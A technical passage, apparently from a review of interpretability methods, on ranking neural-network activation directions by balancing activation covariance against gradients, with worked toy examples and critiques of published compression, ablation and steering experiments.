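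An analyst can detect these false differences with new data. In balanced coordinates, the variance of $r_i^\top x$ and the average of $(g^\top w_i)^2$ both equal $\sigma_i$. The analyst can therefore compute the directions on half the data, measure these two quantities on the other half and multiply them. The product should be close to $\sigma_i^2$, but it will usually be smaller for a direction that ranks high only by chance. The study of the neutrino model uses a stricter rule, keeping a direction only if it reappears in an independent half of the data. With text, all the tokens of a document should go in the same half, since they resemble one another.

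### The cost for a layer 4,096 wide

With 10,000 activations and 2,000 gradients stored at four bytes per number, $X$ takes up 164 megabytes and $Y$ takes up 33. Computing $Y^\top X$ requires $2{,}000\times10{,}000\times4{,}096$, or about 82 billion, multiplications, and the singular value decomposition of the resulting $2{,}000\times10{,}000$ matrix requires a similar amount of computation. A single graphics processor can easily do both.

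Running the network takes well over ten thousand times as many operations as the linear algebra. A forward pass takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter per token, and a backward pass that computes only activation gradients takes about as many. For a model with 8 billion parameters and prompts of 128 tokens, that is about 2 trillion operations per pass, so the 10,000 forward and 2,000 backward passes need about $2.5\times10^{16}$ operations in total.

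If there are more samples than dimensions, it is easier to keep running totals of $S$ and $G$ and discard the samples. Each matrix is $4{,}096\times4{,}096$, or 16.8 million entries. The theorem allows any factors with $S=XX^\top$ and $G=YY^\top$, so the symmetric square roots of $S$ and $G$ can replace the sample matrices. The matrix to decompose is then also $4{,}096\times4{,}096$, however large the dataset is.

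When there are fewer samples than dimensions, working directly from the samples avoids forming either covariance matrix. For the residual stream of 128 tokens taken together, the same 10,000 activations and 2,000 gradients would fill only about 25 gigabytes, and $Y^\top X$ would stay the same size. But the method could find at most 2,000 of the 524,288 directions from these samples.

### Choosing a cut-off

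Based on the theorem, one can set a tolerance, say 1% of the measured output variance, and keep enough directions that the discarded squared values add up to less than that. Hamadouche and Hussain use a similar rule and keep 99.99% of the sum of squared values. In their classifier with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, this leaves 114, 90, 63 and 10 directions. The same threshold applied to variance alone leaves 251, 249, 250 and 248, so nearly all the reduction comes from taking the output into account. Comparing the discarded sum with the measured output variance is a little safer than comparing it with the total, because strong nonlinearity in the network can inflate the total.

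Constantine and Gleich instead recommend cutting at a gap between eigenvalues, and *Global sensitivity metrics from active subspaces* (2015) turns this into the rule of cutting at the largest gap. The reason is stability. If the relative error in the estimated matrix is $\varepsilon$ and is small compared with the gap, the distance between the true and estimated subspaces is at most

$$\frac{4\lambda_1\varepsilon}{\lambda_r-\lambda_{r+1}},$$

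where distance runs from 0 for identical subspaces to 1. Suppose the eigenvalues are 10, 5, 4.9 and 1, and the error is 1%. Cutting after the first gives a distance of at most 0.08, and cutting after the third at most 0.10. Cutting after the second gives no guarantee, since the gap there is no larger than the error in the matrix. They derive this for the gradient covariance alone, but singular vectors depend on gaps in the same way.

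To check whether a gap is real, they recompute the eigenvalues on between 100 and 10,000 resampled datasets, each drawn with replacement from the original samples. A gap is credible if the ranges of the neighbouring eigenvalues do not overlap. They warn that resampling cannot reveal regions that the original sample missed. Language models may have no gap, since Quemy saw the loss decline only smoothly as the number of kept dimensions rose. In that case, an error tolerance is a more sensible way to choose how many dimensions to keep, and the directions near the cutoff deserve little confidence.

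### What the ranking does not give

The method cannot reliably identify individual directions whose values are nearly equal. If $\sigma_1=\sigma_2$, applying the same rotation to the two write directions and the two read directions gives an equally balanced solution. Values of 2.00 and 1.98 are almost as ambiguous, because a new sample can return a different mixture of the two directions. In both cases, the analyst should report the two-dimensional subspace and ablate both components together. The sign is arbitrary even for a well-separated value, since reversing both vectors of a pair changes nothing.

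A layer also can't have more balanced directions than dimensions. Because $R_r^\top W_r$ is the identity, the write directions are linearly independent, so a layer with 4,096 entries has at most 4,096 of them. Researchers use sparse dictionary methods to look for many more features than this, each active on only a few inputs. If a network stores more features than it has dimensions, some balanced directions must combine several features.

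A direction need not have a meaning that a person could describe. The method uses only averages of products of activations and of gradients, and nothing in it favours directions that have one. When the output is one number and the later layers are linear, every feature that affects the output ends up in the same balanced pair, even if the features have nothing else in common.

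## Checking the ranking by intervening on the network

The balanced singular values predict how much removing a given set of components will change the output. Only interventions on the trained network can show whether this prediction holds for real activations and large changes, and whether the ranking does better than a simpler one.

### A test at matched numbers of directions

1. Split the data into three parts, keeping each document whole. Estimate all the directions on the first part, make choices such as the layer and the output on the second, and run the interventions on the third.
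2. Rank directions in five ways: by balancing, by variance (the eigenvectors of $S$), by gradients alone (the eigenvectors of $G$), at random, and by a joint score that multiplies each activation by the gradient on the same input.
3. For $k=1,2,4,8$ and so on, keep the top $k$ directions of each ranking and resample the rest. Then do the opposite, resampling the top $k$ and keeping the rest.
4. Divide the mean squared change in the output by twice the output variance. The result is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if the new output is unrelated to the old one.

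If a ranking is good, the network's error is low when it keeps only the top $k$ directions and high when it loses them. If balancing does no better than ranking by variance, the gradients add nothing, and if it does no better than ranking by gradients alone, the covariance adds nothing. Random directions give a baseline for how well $k$ directions do without a ranking.

A small example shows why the test needs many values of $k$. Take four uncorrelated directions, each read linearly by its own output.

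| Direction | Variance | Squared sensitivity | Squared balanced value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.002 | 0.2 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 0.001 | 100 | 0.1 |

The output variance is 7.3, and the error from keeping some of the directions is the share of it that the others contributed.

| Ranking | Order | Error at $k=1$ | Error at $k=2$ | Error at $k=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | B, C, A, D | 45% | 4% | 1% |
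| Variance | A, B, C, D | 97% | 42% | 1% |
| Gradients alone | D, C, B, A | 99% | 58% | 3% |
| Random (average) | any | 75% | 50% | 25% |

At $k=1$, ranking by variance and ranking by gradients both do worse than chance, but at $k=3$ ranking by variance does as well as balancing. Variance is never better than balancing at the same $k$, though it can look better when $k$ differs. For example, the error is 4% with two balanced directions and 1% with three high-variance ones.

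The rankings also need comparable projections. If the columns of $R$ are the $k$ read directions, the rest of the activation can be filled in by linear regression on the $k$ measurements:

$$P = S R\,(R^\top S R)^{-1}R^\top.$$

The reconstruction is the usual orthogonal projection for principal components and the oblique projection $W_rR_r^\top$ for balanced read directions. In every case the kept and discarded parts are uncorrelated, so no ranking does worse merely because its reconstruction was worse. Random read directions do better under this formula than one might expect, because each measurement picks up some of the highest-variance directions.

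If the kept and discarded parts are independent and the layer carries everything the output depends on, the two errors at each $k$ add up to 1 plus the share of output variance that comes from interactions between the two parts. A linear network has no such interactions, so the sum is exactly 1. A sum well below 1 suggests that the information also reaches the output by another route, as in Schiffman's name-completion task.

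Curves over $k$ test nested groups of directions, so they can look good even if the order within a group is wrong. A direct test of the order is to ablate the components one at a time and compare each effect with $\sigma_i^2$. In *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, Nakamura (2026) found that the singular-value order of differences between two models' activations matched the ablation order in Gemma-2-9B but not in Llama-3.1-8B, where removing the second direction alone had almost no effect.

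### High variance is not enough in GPT-2

*Variance Is Not Importance* uses perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, to measure how well GPT-2 predicts text after a projection onto its top principal components in blocks 3 to 8. A perplexity of 47 means the predictions are as uncertain as an even choice among 47 tokens. The last column gives the corresponding increase in average loss.

| Dimensions kept (of 768) | Share of variance | Perplexity | Added loss per token |
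|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 100% | 47 | 0 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 | 1.13 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 | 2.41 |
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 | 4.29 |

Reconstructing 95% of the variance does not preserve the model's predictions, and even reconstructing 99.9% triples the perplexity. This is strong evidence against choosing a cut-off by share of variance.

However, the paper's explanation does not fit the result. It defines importance as variance times sensitivity, reports that sensitivity is roughly uniform across all 768 dimensions, and concludes that importance is spread broadly. But if sensitivity is roughly uniform, importance should be about as concentrated as variance. The eight directions with 95% of the variance should then have about 95% of the importance, and keeping only those eight should do little harm.

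The sensitivity measurement is one possible problem. The experiment adds random noise along each principal component, scaled to 1% of the activation's length, and averages the change in the log probability of the next token. If it averages the changes with their signs, increases and decreases largely cancel, and a sensitive direction can look insensitive.

The variance may also come largely from a single token position. *The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) found that the first token of a sequence has an unusually large activation in GPT-2 small, and that several of the model's leading directions mainly encode position. In a sequence of 256 tokens, one token 1,000 units away from the others produces a variance of about 3,900 along that direction, roughly the total for 768 directions with a variance of 5 each. Keeping such a direction separates the first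 token from the rest but preserves almost nothing about the words. Recomputing the principal components without the first position would show how much of the result is due to that position.

The perplexity test also doesn't compare principal components with other directions at the same $k$. It shows that the top 8, 64 and 256 principal components are not enough, but not that the same number of other directions would do better. The evaluation uses only 16 held-out samples, which is enough to detect a seventyfold rise in perplexity but would be a small sample for comparing two good rankings.

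A second experiment, on Mistral 7B, does compare two sets of directions. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the directions in one set of activations that correlate most strongly with directions in another. The top 128 CCA directions linking block 15 to block 31 overlap with the top 128 principal components by only 4%. If overlap means the average squared cosine between the subspaces, two random 128-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space would overlap by about 3%, so choosing directions by variance was hardly better than chance at finding the ones that predict the later layer. The CCA directions also predicted block 31 with an $R^2$ 23% higher than the principal components did. But the experiment did not intervene on the network, and a direction can correlate with a later activation without causing any part of it.

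### Hamadouche and Hussain's compressed classifiers

Hamadouche and Hussain studied a classifier with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, trained on handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They also tested a larger network, with hidden layers of 2,048, 1,024, 1,024 and 512 neurons, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. For each network, they chose directions by activation covariance (reachability), by gradients (observability) and by the balanced combination. With each method, they kept enough directions to reach 99.99% of that method's total. They then projected the hidden layers onto the chosen directions without retraining.

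| Directions | MNIST total | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 total | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,024 | 96.60% | 4,608 | 54.45% |
| Reachability | 998 | 96.60% | 4,319 | 54.53% |
| Observability | 661 | 96.60% | 2,199 | 54.52% |
| Balanced | 277 | 96.00% | 1,339 | 53.71% |

Balancing keeps far fewer directions, and accuracy barely falls. This shows that a fairly small subspace is enough for both classifiers, but not that balancing finds a better subspace than PCA. On MNIST, the reachability projection kept 998 directions and the balanced one kept 277, but there is no result for the top 277 principal components. As in the four-direction example, a ranking may look best or worst only because of where its threshold fell.

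Accuracy is also a coarse measure here. The MNIST test set has 2,000 images, so the drop from 96.60% to 96.00% is a net loss of 12 correct classifications. Cross-entropy, which also responds to changes in confidence, rose from 0.199 to 0.254 with the balanced projection and was unchanged to three decimal places with the observability projection.

Some of the damage may come from the projection rather than the directions, because Hamadouche and Hussain orthonormalise the write directions, and the error guarantee no longer holds after that step.

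The paper's main result comes from training new networks with layer widths equal to the balanced counts. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the number of parameters from 9.97 million to 1.69 million and made the network about three times as fast on a graphics processor, with almost no change in accuracy. The paper compares these networks with others of the same widths.

| Method, at the balanced widths | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
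|---|---|---|
| Balanced projection of the original network | 96.00% | 53.71% |
| Removing neurons, no fine-tuning | 34.50% | 11.40% |
| Removing neurons, then fine-tuning | 91.75% | 55.22% |
| New network | 95.45% | 54.44% |
| New network trained to imitate the original | 94.70% | 54.65% |

Only the four layer widths of the new networks are derived from the original, so these networks do not test the directions. Any method that produced the same widths would have led to the same networks. Testing the widths would require networks with the same number of parameters distributed differently across the layers.

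On CIFAR-10, removing neurons and fine-tuning gave 55.22% accuracy, against 54.44% for training the new network. The difference is 78 images out of 10,000, which is close to what chance could produce. On MNIST the new network was clearly better. Neither result is evidence for balanced directions, since both networks used the balanced widths but not the directions.

The first two rows do compare methods at the same $k$ without retraining. On MNIST, 277 balanced dimensions kept 96.00% accuracy, while 277 neurons kept 34.50%. But single neurons are a weak alternative, because a subspace can combine information from all 256 neurons of a layer. The projection also restores each layer's average activation, whereas removing a neuron deletes its average. The more important comparison is with principal components, which would have both advantages too.

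Overfitting is another reason for caution about the CIFAR-10 accuracies. The new network has a sixth of the original's parameters but a lower cross-entropy, 1.52 against 1.74. This suggests that the original was overconfident on new images, so a smaller network could match its accuracy partly because it overfits less.

### The Local Interaction Basis

The clearest earlier attempt to combine activations and gradients in language models is the Local Interaction Basis (LIB), which Bushnaq and colleagues developed in 2024. They were looking for directions that people could interpret and that would interact with only a few directions in the next layer. The method works backwards from the last layer of interest, where it uses ordinary principal components. At each earlier layer it follows these steps:

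1. Centre the activations, apply PCA and drop directions with almost no variance.
2. Whiten the rest, which means rescaling every remaining direction to variance 1.
3. Compute the Jacobian of the next layer's features with respect to these whitened coordinates, and average $J^\top J$ over the data.
4. Rotate to the eigenvectors of this average, drop those with eigenvalues near zero, and multiply each coordinate by the square root of its eigenvalue.

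This is balancing in different coordinates. Whitening replaces $x$ with $\tilde x = S^{-1/2}(x-\bar x)$, up to a rotation. By the chain rule, the Jacobian with respect to $\tilde x$ is $JS^{1/2}$, so the average in step 3 is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[S^{1/2}J^\top J\,S^{1/2}\right] = S^{1/2}GS^{1/2}.$$

This matrix has the same eigenvalues as $SG$, namely $\sigma_i^2$. The resulting features are the balanced components $z_i$ multiplied by $\sqrt{\sigma_i}$. The only important difference from the procedure for ranking effects on the output is that the LIB uses the next layer's features as the output. Bushnaq and colleagues also tried a global version that used the final layer instead. It gave similar results on a small arithmetic network and a small language model, so they kept the local version, which required less computation.

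The arithmetic network is a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113. Bushnaq and colleagues trained it five times from different random starting points and removed features while keeping accuracy above 99.9%. The LIB usually needed slightly fewer features than PCA, but the difference varied a lot between the five networks. Of their experiments, this is the closest to the test above, because they ablated directions from two rankings and counted how many had to stay.

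They also looked for directions that received information from earlier layers but passed none on. Among the first 25 directions between the attention layer and the MLP, they counted 14 of these for PCA and 3 for the LIB, in total across the five networks. The count is rough because it relied on manual inspection of interaction graphs. But one would expect gradients to bring this kind of improvement, because variance alone cannot distinguish leftover information from information that later layers use.

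The method did better on a CIFAR-10 classifier with two hidden layers of 60 neurons. In each layer, the LIB found a single direction that mostly separated animals from vehicles, whereas PCA spread the distinction over several directions. The researchers then set the component along this direction to its average for the image's true group, animals or vehicles, and accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%. The gain confirms that later layers use the direction to distinguish animals from vehicles, but it does not mean that the network has improved, because the intervention gives it part of the correct answer.

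The results on language models were disappointing. In GPT-2 small, the first four LIB directions encoded token position and were easy to interpret, but randomly selected directions mostly had no clear meaning. The same was largely true of PCA directions. The group also ablated edges, removing one direction's effect on one direction in the next layer while keeping its other effects. With either basis, they could remove between 80% and 95% of the edges before the loss rose by 0.1. The LIB needed slightly fewer edges in some layers, but the results were noisy. Its advantage was more consistent in TinyStories-1M, a language model with about a million parameters, which was small enough that they could compute Jacobians on 10 million tokens instead of about half a million.

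In language models, the group tested whether the directions were interpretable and interacted sparsely. They did not compare errors after keeping or removing the top $k$ directions, so their results are not evidence that balancing ranks causal effects badly in those models. A direction can have a large effect on the output without being interpretable or interacting sparsely. Balancing could also rank effects better and still produce dense edges, because it minimises a bound on output error and has no term that rewards sparse interactions.

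Bushnaq and colleagues suspected that the method failed because it allows at most one feature per dimension. A reader commenting on a summary from Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation where the group did this work, suggested instead that a softmax inside the attention layers can saturate and block gradients. Someone who replied doubted this because averaging gradients along a whole path from a baseline to the actual activation had given similar results. Those results make a simple failure of gradients at single points less likely, but they don't rule out other nonlinear problems.

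Some members of the group then moved from decomposing activations to decomposing weights. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) presents their latest method, which writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each an outer product of two vectors. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so the old limit on the number of features no longer applies. A second network estimates which pieces the model needs for each token. Training penalises the decomposition if the output changes when an adversary removes any combination of the supposedly unnecessary pieces, fully or partly. The group applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and found many interpretable pieces.

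This approach makes intervention part of the training objective instead of a check at the end. It also sets a stricter standard than a ranking does, because it searches adversarially for combinations of removals whose errors don't cancel. Ablating everything below rank $k$ tests only one combination, and its errors may cancel.

### Weighting each activation by its own gradient

Balancing averages activations and gradients separately. A direction can therefore score highly because it varies a lot on some inputs and affects the output strongly on others, even if the two never happen together. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Beyond Variance*, propose an objective that keeps each activation together with its own gradient. Their method, Fisher-aligned subspace compression, looks for the projection $P$ of rank $k$ that minimises

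$$\mathcal{J}(P) = \mathbb{E}\left[\big(g^\top (I-P)x\big)^2\right],$$

where $x$ is the centred activation and $g$ is the gradient of the loss at the same input. Replacing $x$ with $Px$ changes the loss by about $-g^\top(I-P)x$, so the objective is the average squared first-order change in the loss.

The relationship to balancing is simple. Suppose $g$ comes from one random input and $x$ from another, independent one. The same average is then

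$$\mathbb{E}\left[\big(g^\top (I-P)x\big)^2\right] = \mathrm{Tr}\left[G\,(I-P)\,S\,(I-P)^\top\right],$$

which is the quantity that balancing minimises. The two objectives agree when the gradient is the same at every input, as in a linear network with one output. They can disagree when activations and gradients depend on each other.

Joint weighting is better for a direction that varies only on inputs where changing it doesn't affect the output. Its joint score is zero, which is also its true effect, while balancing gives it a positive score. But joint weighting can underestimate an effect. For example, suppose $x$ is a standard Gaussian and the output is $x$ clipped to $[-1, 1]$. The gradient is 1 on the 68% of inputs inside that range and 0 on the rest.

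| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Balanced score, $\mathbb{E}[g^2]\,\mathbb{E}[x^2]$ | 0.68 |
| Joint score, $\mathbb{E}[g^2x^2]$ | 0.20 |
| Mean squared output change from mean ablation | 0.52 |

The joint score is too low because it ignores every input outside the range, where mean ablation changes the output most. The balanced score is too high, as an upper bound should be. Neither method is safe to choose in advance, so the test should include the joint score among the alternatives.

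Partway through their derivation, Shihab and colleagues replace the joint average in this objective with a product of separate averages, $\Sigma_{xg}\Sigma_{gg}\Sigma_{xg}^\top$, where $\Sigma_{xg}=\mathbb{E}[xg^\top]$ and $\Sigma_{gg}=\mathbb{E}[gg^\top]$, so they do not minimise the objective itself. The two cannot be equal, because doubling every gradient multiplies the objective by 4 and this matrix by 16. The matrix is also zero whenever activations and gradients are uncorrelated. In the example with the limited output, they are uncorrelated by symmetry, so the published formula would give a score of zero to the only direction that affects the output. Their last step adds outer products of eigenvectors that are generally not orthogonal, which does not produce a projection without a further correction.

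Their experiments therefore test the algorithm they ran, which may not minimise the joint objective. They estimated the directions on 4,096 samples of web text, compressed several language models and tested the compressed models on separate benchmarks. The results below are for Mistral-7B with half the original rank. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects, and LAMA asks the model to complete factual statements.

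| Method | Perplexity | MMLU | LAMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.24 | 62.3% | 54.1% |
| PCA | 6.12 | 51.5% | 42.8% |
| PCA on activations times gradients | 5.88 | 54.8% | 46.5% |
| Fisher-aligned subspaces | 5.65 | 57.8% | 50.4% |

Every compressed model in the table has the same rank, so this comparison meets the most important requirement. Using gradients helped on all three measures. PCA increased the average loss by about 0.16 per token, and the Fisher-aligned method increased it by about 0.08. The method in the third row multiplies each activation by its gradient, coordinate by coordinate, before applying PCA, and its results fall between the other two.

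The Fisher-aligned method's advantage over PCA depends strongly on $k$. On MMLU, it was 6.1 percentage points with 40% of the rank, 6.3 with 50%, 4.1 with 60% and 0.7 with 80%. One would expect this if most of the useful directions fit into 80% of the rank whichever method chooses them. An experiment run only at 80% would have found almost no difference.

Shihab and colleagues also measured how strongly activations and gradients correlate in each layer. In the 20% of Mistral-7B's layers where the correlation was strongest, their method beat PCA on LAMA by 13.1 percentage points with 40% of the rank. The gap was only 0.3 points in the 20% where it was weakest. This fits the idea that pairing activations with their own gradients matters most where the two depend on each other. But the pattern may partly reflect the formula, because $\Sigma_{xg}$ contains little signal in layers with weak correlations.

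The experiments did not include random directions, eigenvectors of the full gradient covariance or balanced directions. They also only kept directions and never removed the top ones from an otherwise intact model. It is therefore unclear whether joint weighting beats balancing, or whether any sensible use of gradients would have done about as well.

There is a cheap way to find out. Compute the balanced pairs as usual and then sort them again by

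$$\mathbb{E}\left[\|Jw_i\|^2\,z_i^2\right],$$

with the Jacobian and the component taken from the same input. The balanced score is the product of the two separate averages, $\mathbb{E}\|Jw_i\|^2\cdot\mathbb{E}[z_i^2]=\sigma_i^2$. Both orders use the same directions, so any difference between their curves comes from the pairing. This does not find the best subspace for the joint objective, which has no solution by a single eigenvalue decomposition, but it isolates what the pairing contributes.

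### Removing the top and bottom of a ranking

Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Input Activations*, ran a version of the removal test on the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of many learned features, only a few of which are active at once. They ranked the features in layer 9 of Gemma 2 9B Instruct twice, once by activation alone and once by activation times gradient, a form of joint weighting. Then they set the top $K$ features to zero and counted how many reading-comprehension questions the model still answered exactly, using only questions it had answered correctly before the intervention.

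| Features removed | Correct, ranked by activation | Correct, ranked by activation times gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 94.8% | 80.5% |
| Top 10 | 91.8% | 51.2% |
| Top 20 | 85.5% | 39.5% |
| Top 30 | 75.4% | 37.8% |
| Half of the active features | 53.4% | 30.6% |

Removing the top 10 features by the gradient-based ranking did more damage than removing half of the active features by activation alone. When the same number of features is removed under each ranking, the difference is large, and it appears at every $K$ tested.

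The two methods gave similar results when the bottom features were removed. The model still answered at least 98% of the questions correctly in every case, and ranking by activation was very slightly better for $K$ of 10 and above. A ranking can therefore look good on this test because it puts features that matter little at the bottom, even if it orders the top features badly.

The result is weaker evidence for a fixed ranking, because Shu and colleagues computed a new ranking for each question from the gradient of the answer to that question. A balanced ranking has the harder task of working on inputs that were not used to create it. Setting features to zero can also produce unusual activations. Removing the same number of randomly chosen active features would have shown how much damage comes simply from removing that many.

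### When gradients alone predict the effect

Some interventions don't depend on how far a component normally varies. In activation steering, a researcher adds a fixed vector $v$ to the activation to change a model's behaviour. To first order, this changes the output by $Jv$, which doesn't involve the activation covariance, so gradients alone should be the right way to rank directions for steering.

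*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with multiple-choice questions about whether behaviour is taboo, normal or expected. The steering vectors shifted models toward particular answer letters. The researchers computed the gradients of the differences between the letters' logits on training prompts. They kept between 2 and 16 leading directions of these gradients, choosing the number on validation prompts. They then split each steering vector into the part inside the subspace spanned by these directions and the part outside it. The inside part had 15.4% of the squared length but retained 96.3% of the effect on test prompts.

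The separation of training, validation and test prompts is a good model for testing rankings, and so is the choice of controls, which included ten random directions matched to a covariance, not just to a length. When a few directions hold most of a layer's variance, a uniformly random direction usually overlaps little with them, so it is an easy baseline to beat.

The high retention is partly a consequence of the method. If the model responds linearly, the effect of $v$ is its inner product with the gradient, so a subspace that contains nearly all of the gradient must retain nearly all of the effect. The experiment mainly confirms that the linear approximation worked for these vectors, which the researchers added about three quarters of the way through each model. Ablation changes each component by an amount that depends on its usual variation, so a gradient-only ranking that works for steering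 can still fail for ablation, as it does for direction D in the four-direction example.

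## How nonlinearity distorts the ranking

Gradients measure the effect of very small changes to an activation, but ablation usually makes large ones. Gradient estimates match the effects of ablation if the later layers are linear. In a trained network they can differ by any factor, so a direction can rank last and still determine the output. Small made-up layers can illustrate this because we can calculate both their balanced values and the true effects exactly.

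### Saturation

Let a layer have one entry $h$ that is close to $+1$ on half of the inputs and close to $-1$ on the other half, and let the output be $y=\tanh(10h)$. The function $\tanh$ rises from $-1$ to $1$ and is nearly flat except close to zero, so $y$ is almost exactly the sign of $h$. Its slope at $h=\pm1$ is

$$10\,(1-\tanh^2 10)\approx 8.2\times10^{-8},$$

or about 8 in 100 million. The variance of $h$ is 1, so the squared balanced value is about $7\times10^{-15}$. Yet mean ablation sets $h$ to 0 and changes the output by 1 on every input. Resample ablation flips the sign half of the time, for a mean squared change of 2, which is what we would get by replacing the output with that of an unrelated input.

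Now add a second entry $h_2$, independent of the first and with variance 1, that the output barely uses:

$$y=\tanh(10h_1)+0.01\,h_2.$$

The gradient is $(8.2\times10^{-8},\ 0.01)$ at every input. The only balanced pair has a squared value of 0.0001 and depends almost entirely on $h_2$. Keeping only that pair loses 99.99% of the output's variance. The saturated input in Moon's second network, where the leading local value fell, is a milder case of the same problem.

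Covariance balancing's bound on the output error does not prevent this, because it assumes Gaussian activations. If the output differs between two points, it must have a slope somewhere between them, and Gaussian data has no gaps, so some inputs land on that slope. If $h$ were Gaussian with the same mean and variance, about 8% of inputs would lie within 0.1 of zero, where the slope is between 4 and 10. The average squared gradient would be 5.3, which exceeds the output variance of 0.92, so the bound would hold. With two clusters, the slope lies in the gap between them, where no data contribute to the average squared gradient.

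Some spread within the clusters hardly helps. If $h$ has a standard deviation of 0.2 around $+1$ and $-1$, the average squared gradient is still only about 0.0003. Nearly all of that average comes from about one input in 4,000, so a sample of 2,000 gradients would probably contain none of these inputs.

An analyst can detect this failure by comparing the sum of the squared balanced values with the measured output variance. For Gaussian activations, the sum is always at least as large as the variance. Here it is 10,000 times smaller, so the assumptions behind that bound don't hold. The comparison can miss a saturated direction if a steep but unimportant direction elsewhere raises the sum. The test at matched numbers of directions is more reliable, because the error stays high however many top-ranked directions the network keeps, and removing the lowest-ranked ones does a lot of damage.

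### Interactions

Let $h_1$ and $h_2$ be independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and let $y=h_1h_2$. The gradient is $(h_2, h_1)$. Its entries are uncorrelated with mean square 1, so $S$ and $G$ are the identity and both balanced values are 1.

| Entries removed | Sum of squared balanced values | Mean squared change, mean ablation | Mean squared change, resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 1 | 1 | 2 |
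| $h_2$ | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Removing both entries does no more damage than removing one, because removing either factor eliminates the product. The balanced values, however, imply that the second removal does as much damage as the first. This overestimate grows with the number of factors. For a product of five independent entries with mean 0 and variance 1, the squared values add up to 5 but the output variance is 1.

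The tie between the two values makes matters worse, since any rotation of the pair is an equally valid answer. Suppose the entries are Gaussian and the computation happens to return the diagonals $u=(h_1+h_2)/\sqrt2$ and $v=(h_1-h_2)/\sqrt2$. In these coordinates the output is

$$y=\tfrac12u^2-\tfrac12v^2.$$

Resampling $u$ or $v$ alone now causes a mean squared change of 1, and resampling both causes a mean squared change of 2, so the effects add exactly. Whether two tied components appear to interact can therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of axes.

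Removing components separately and then together reveals interactions between them. If the joint effect is smaller than the sum of the separate effects, the components probably work like factors in a product.

### Normalisation layers and backup pathways

Transformers contain normalisation layers, which rescale each token's vector to a standard length. Removing some directions shortens the vector, so the rescaling enlarges the components that remain. If the removed directions have mean zero and hold 99% of the squared length, mean ablation leaves a vector a tenth as long, and normalisation makes the remaining components ten times larger. A linear estimate from the gradient at the original activation would only double them. Resampling mostly avoids this problem because the replacement values have about the usual length. A large difference between the results of mean and resample ablation therefore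 suggests that normalisation may be distorting the ranking.

A backup pathway produces the opposite pattern from a product, with small separate effects and a large joint one. Let $h_1$ and $h_2$ both carry the same value, $+1$ or $-1$. The output equals $h_1$ when $|h_1|>0.5$ and $h_2$ otherwise. The gradient is $(1,0)$ on all the data, but setting $h_1$ to zero doesn't change the output, because the output then equals $h_2$, which has the same value.

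Balancing handles this correctly if both copies are in the chosen state. The read direction is $(1,0)$, and the write direction is $(1,1)$ because the two entries always move together. Ablating the component along its write direction sets both copies to zero and changes the output by 1, as the balanced value predicts. If the second copy is at another token position, outside the state, the balanced value is still 1 but the ablation has no effect. This happened in Schiffman's name-completion task when the intervention covered only the final token.

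### A weak state that drives the others

Otto and colleagues tested covariance balancing on a system of three variables in which a product hides the most important one:

$$\dot x_1=-x_1+20x_1x_3+u,\qquad \dot x_2=-2x_2+20x_2x_3+u,\qquad \dot x_3=-5x_3+u,$$

with output $y=x_1+x_2+x_3$. A dot denotes the rate of change over time. The third variable decays fastest and has little variance, but $x_1$ grows whenever $x_3$ is above 0.05.

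The equations can be solved exactly when all three variables start at the same value $u_0$ and no further input arrives. With $u_0=1$, $x_1$ rises to a peak of about 25 while $x_3$ decays. With $u_0=0.5$, $x_1$ peaks at only 1.9, so doubling the starting value makes the peak 13 times higher. Without $x_3$, $x_1$ would never grow. At the higher peak, the derivative of $x_1$ with respect to the starting value of $x_3$ is about 93, compared with 25 for the starting value of $x_1$.

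PCA gives $x_3$ little weight because its variance is low. Balancing the system linearised at rest instead misses the products, which vanish there. The resulting Hankel singular values are about 0.80, 0.05 and 0.003, so the last direction looks safe to delete, even though a third of its squared length lies along $x_3$.

Otto and colleagues sampled activations and gradients at 22 points in total from two such responses, with $u_0=0.5$ and $u_0=1$. Their two-variable model predicted 100 new responses about as accurately as a model whose projection was tuned directly for prediction error. The tuning method, trajectory-based optimization for oblique projections (TrOOP), improves the projection by gradient descent. The sampled gradients revealed the interaction because they were taken at states where it was active, and gradients taken only at rest would have missed it.

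### The jet flow

The larger test is a simulated jet of fluid with 100,000 state variables. A small disturbance near the nozzle grows quickly as the flow carries it downstream. Otto and colleagues used 12 simulated disturbances for training and 25 for testing, and built 40-dimensional models from four projections.

| Projection | Forecast |
|---|---|
| PCA | Missed the growth of the disturbance |
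| Balancing around the equilibrium | Captured the early growth, then blew up |
| Covariance balancing | Accurate early, plausible but inaccurate later |
| TrOOP, started from covariance balancing | Much lower error at later times |

The PCA projection reconstructed the flow best at nearly all times, but its forecast was useless because its directions described the energetic flow downstream and left out the weak upstream disturbance that produces it. Balancing around the equilibrium included this disturbance but relied on a linear approximation that became invalid as the disturbance grew.

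The performance of covariance balancing also depended on the number of dimensions kept. Some choices gave consistently good forecasts, while others led to forecasts that predicted the early growth correctly but then diverged for some of the larger disturbances. The sum of the discarded squared values can only fall as more directions are kept, so it can't be used to detect these failures.

These models are harder to get right than a single-layer ablation because they replace the dynamics at every time step, and each error feeds into the next. Ablating one layer leaves the later layers unchanged. The jet example is more like compressing every layer of a network at once.

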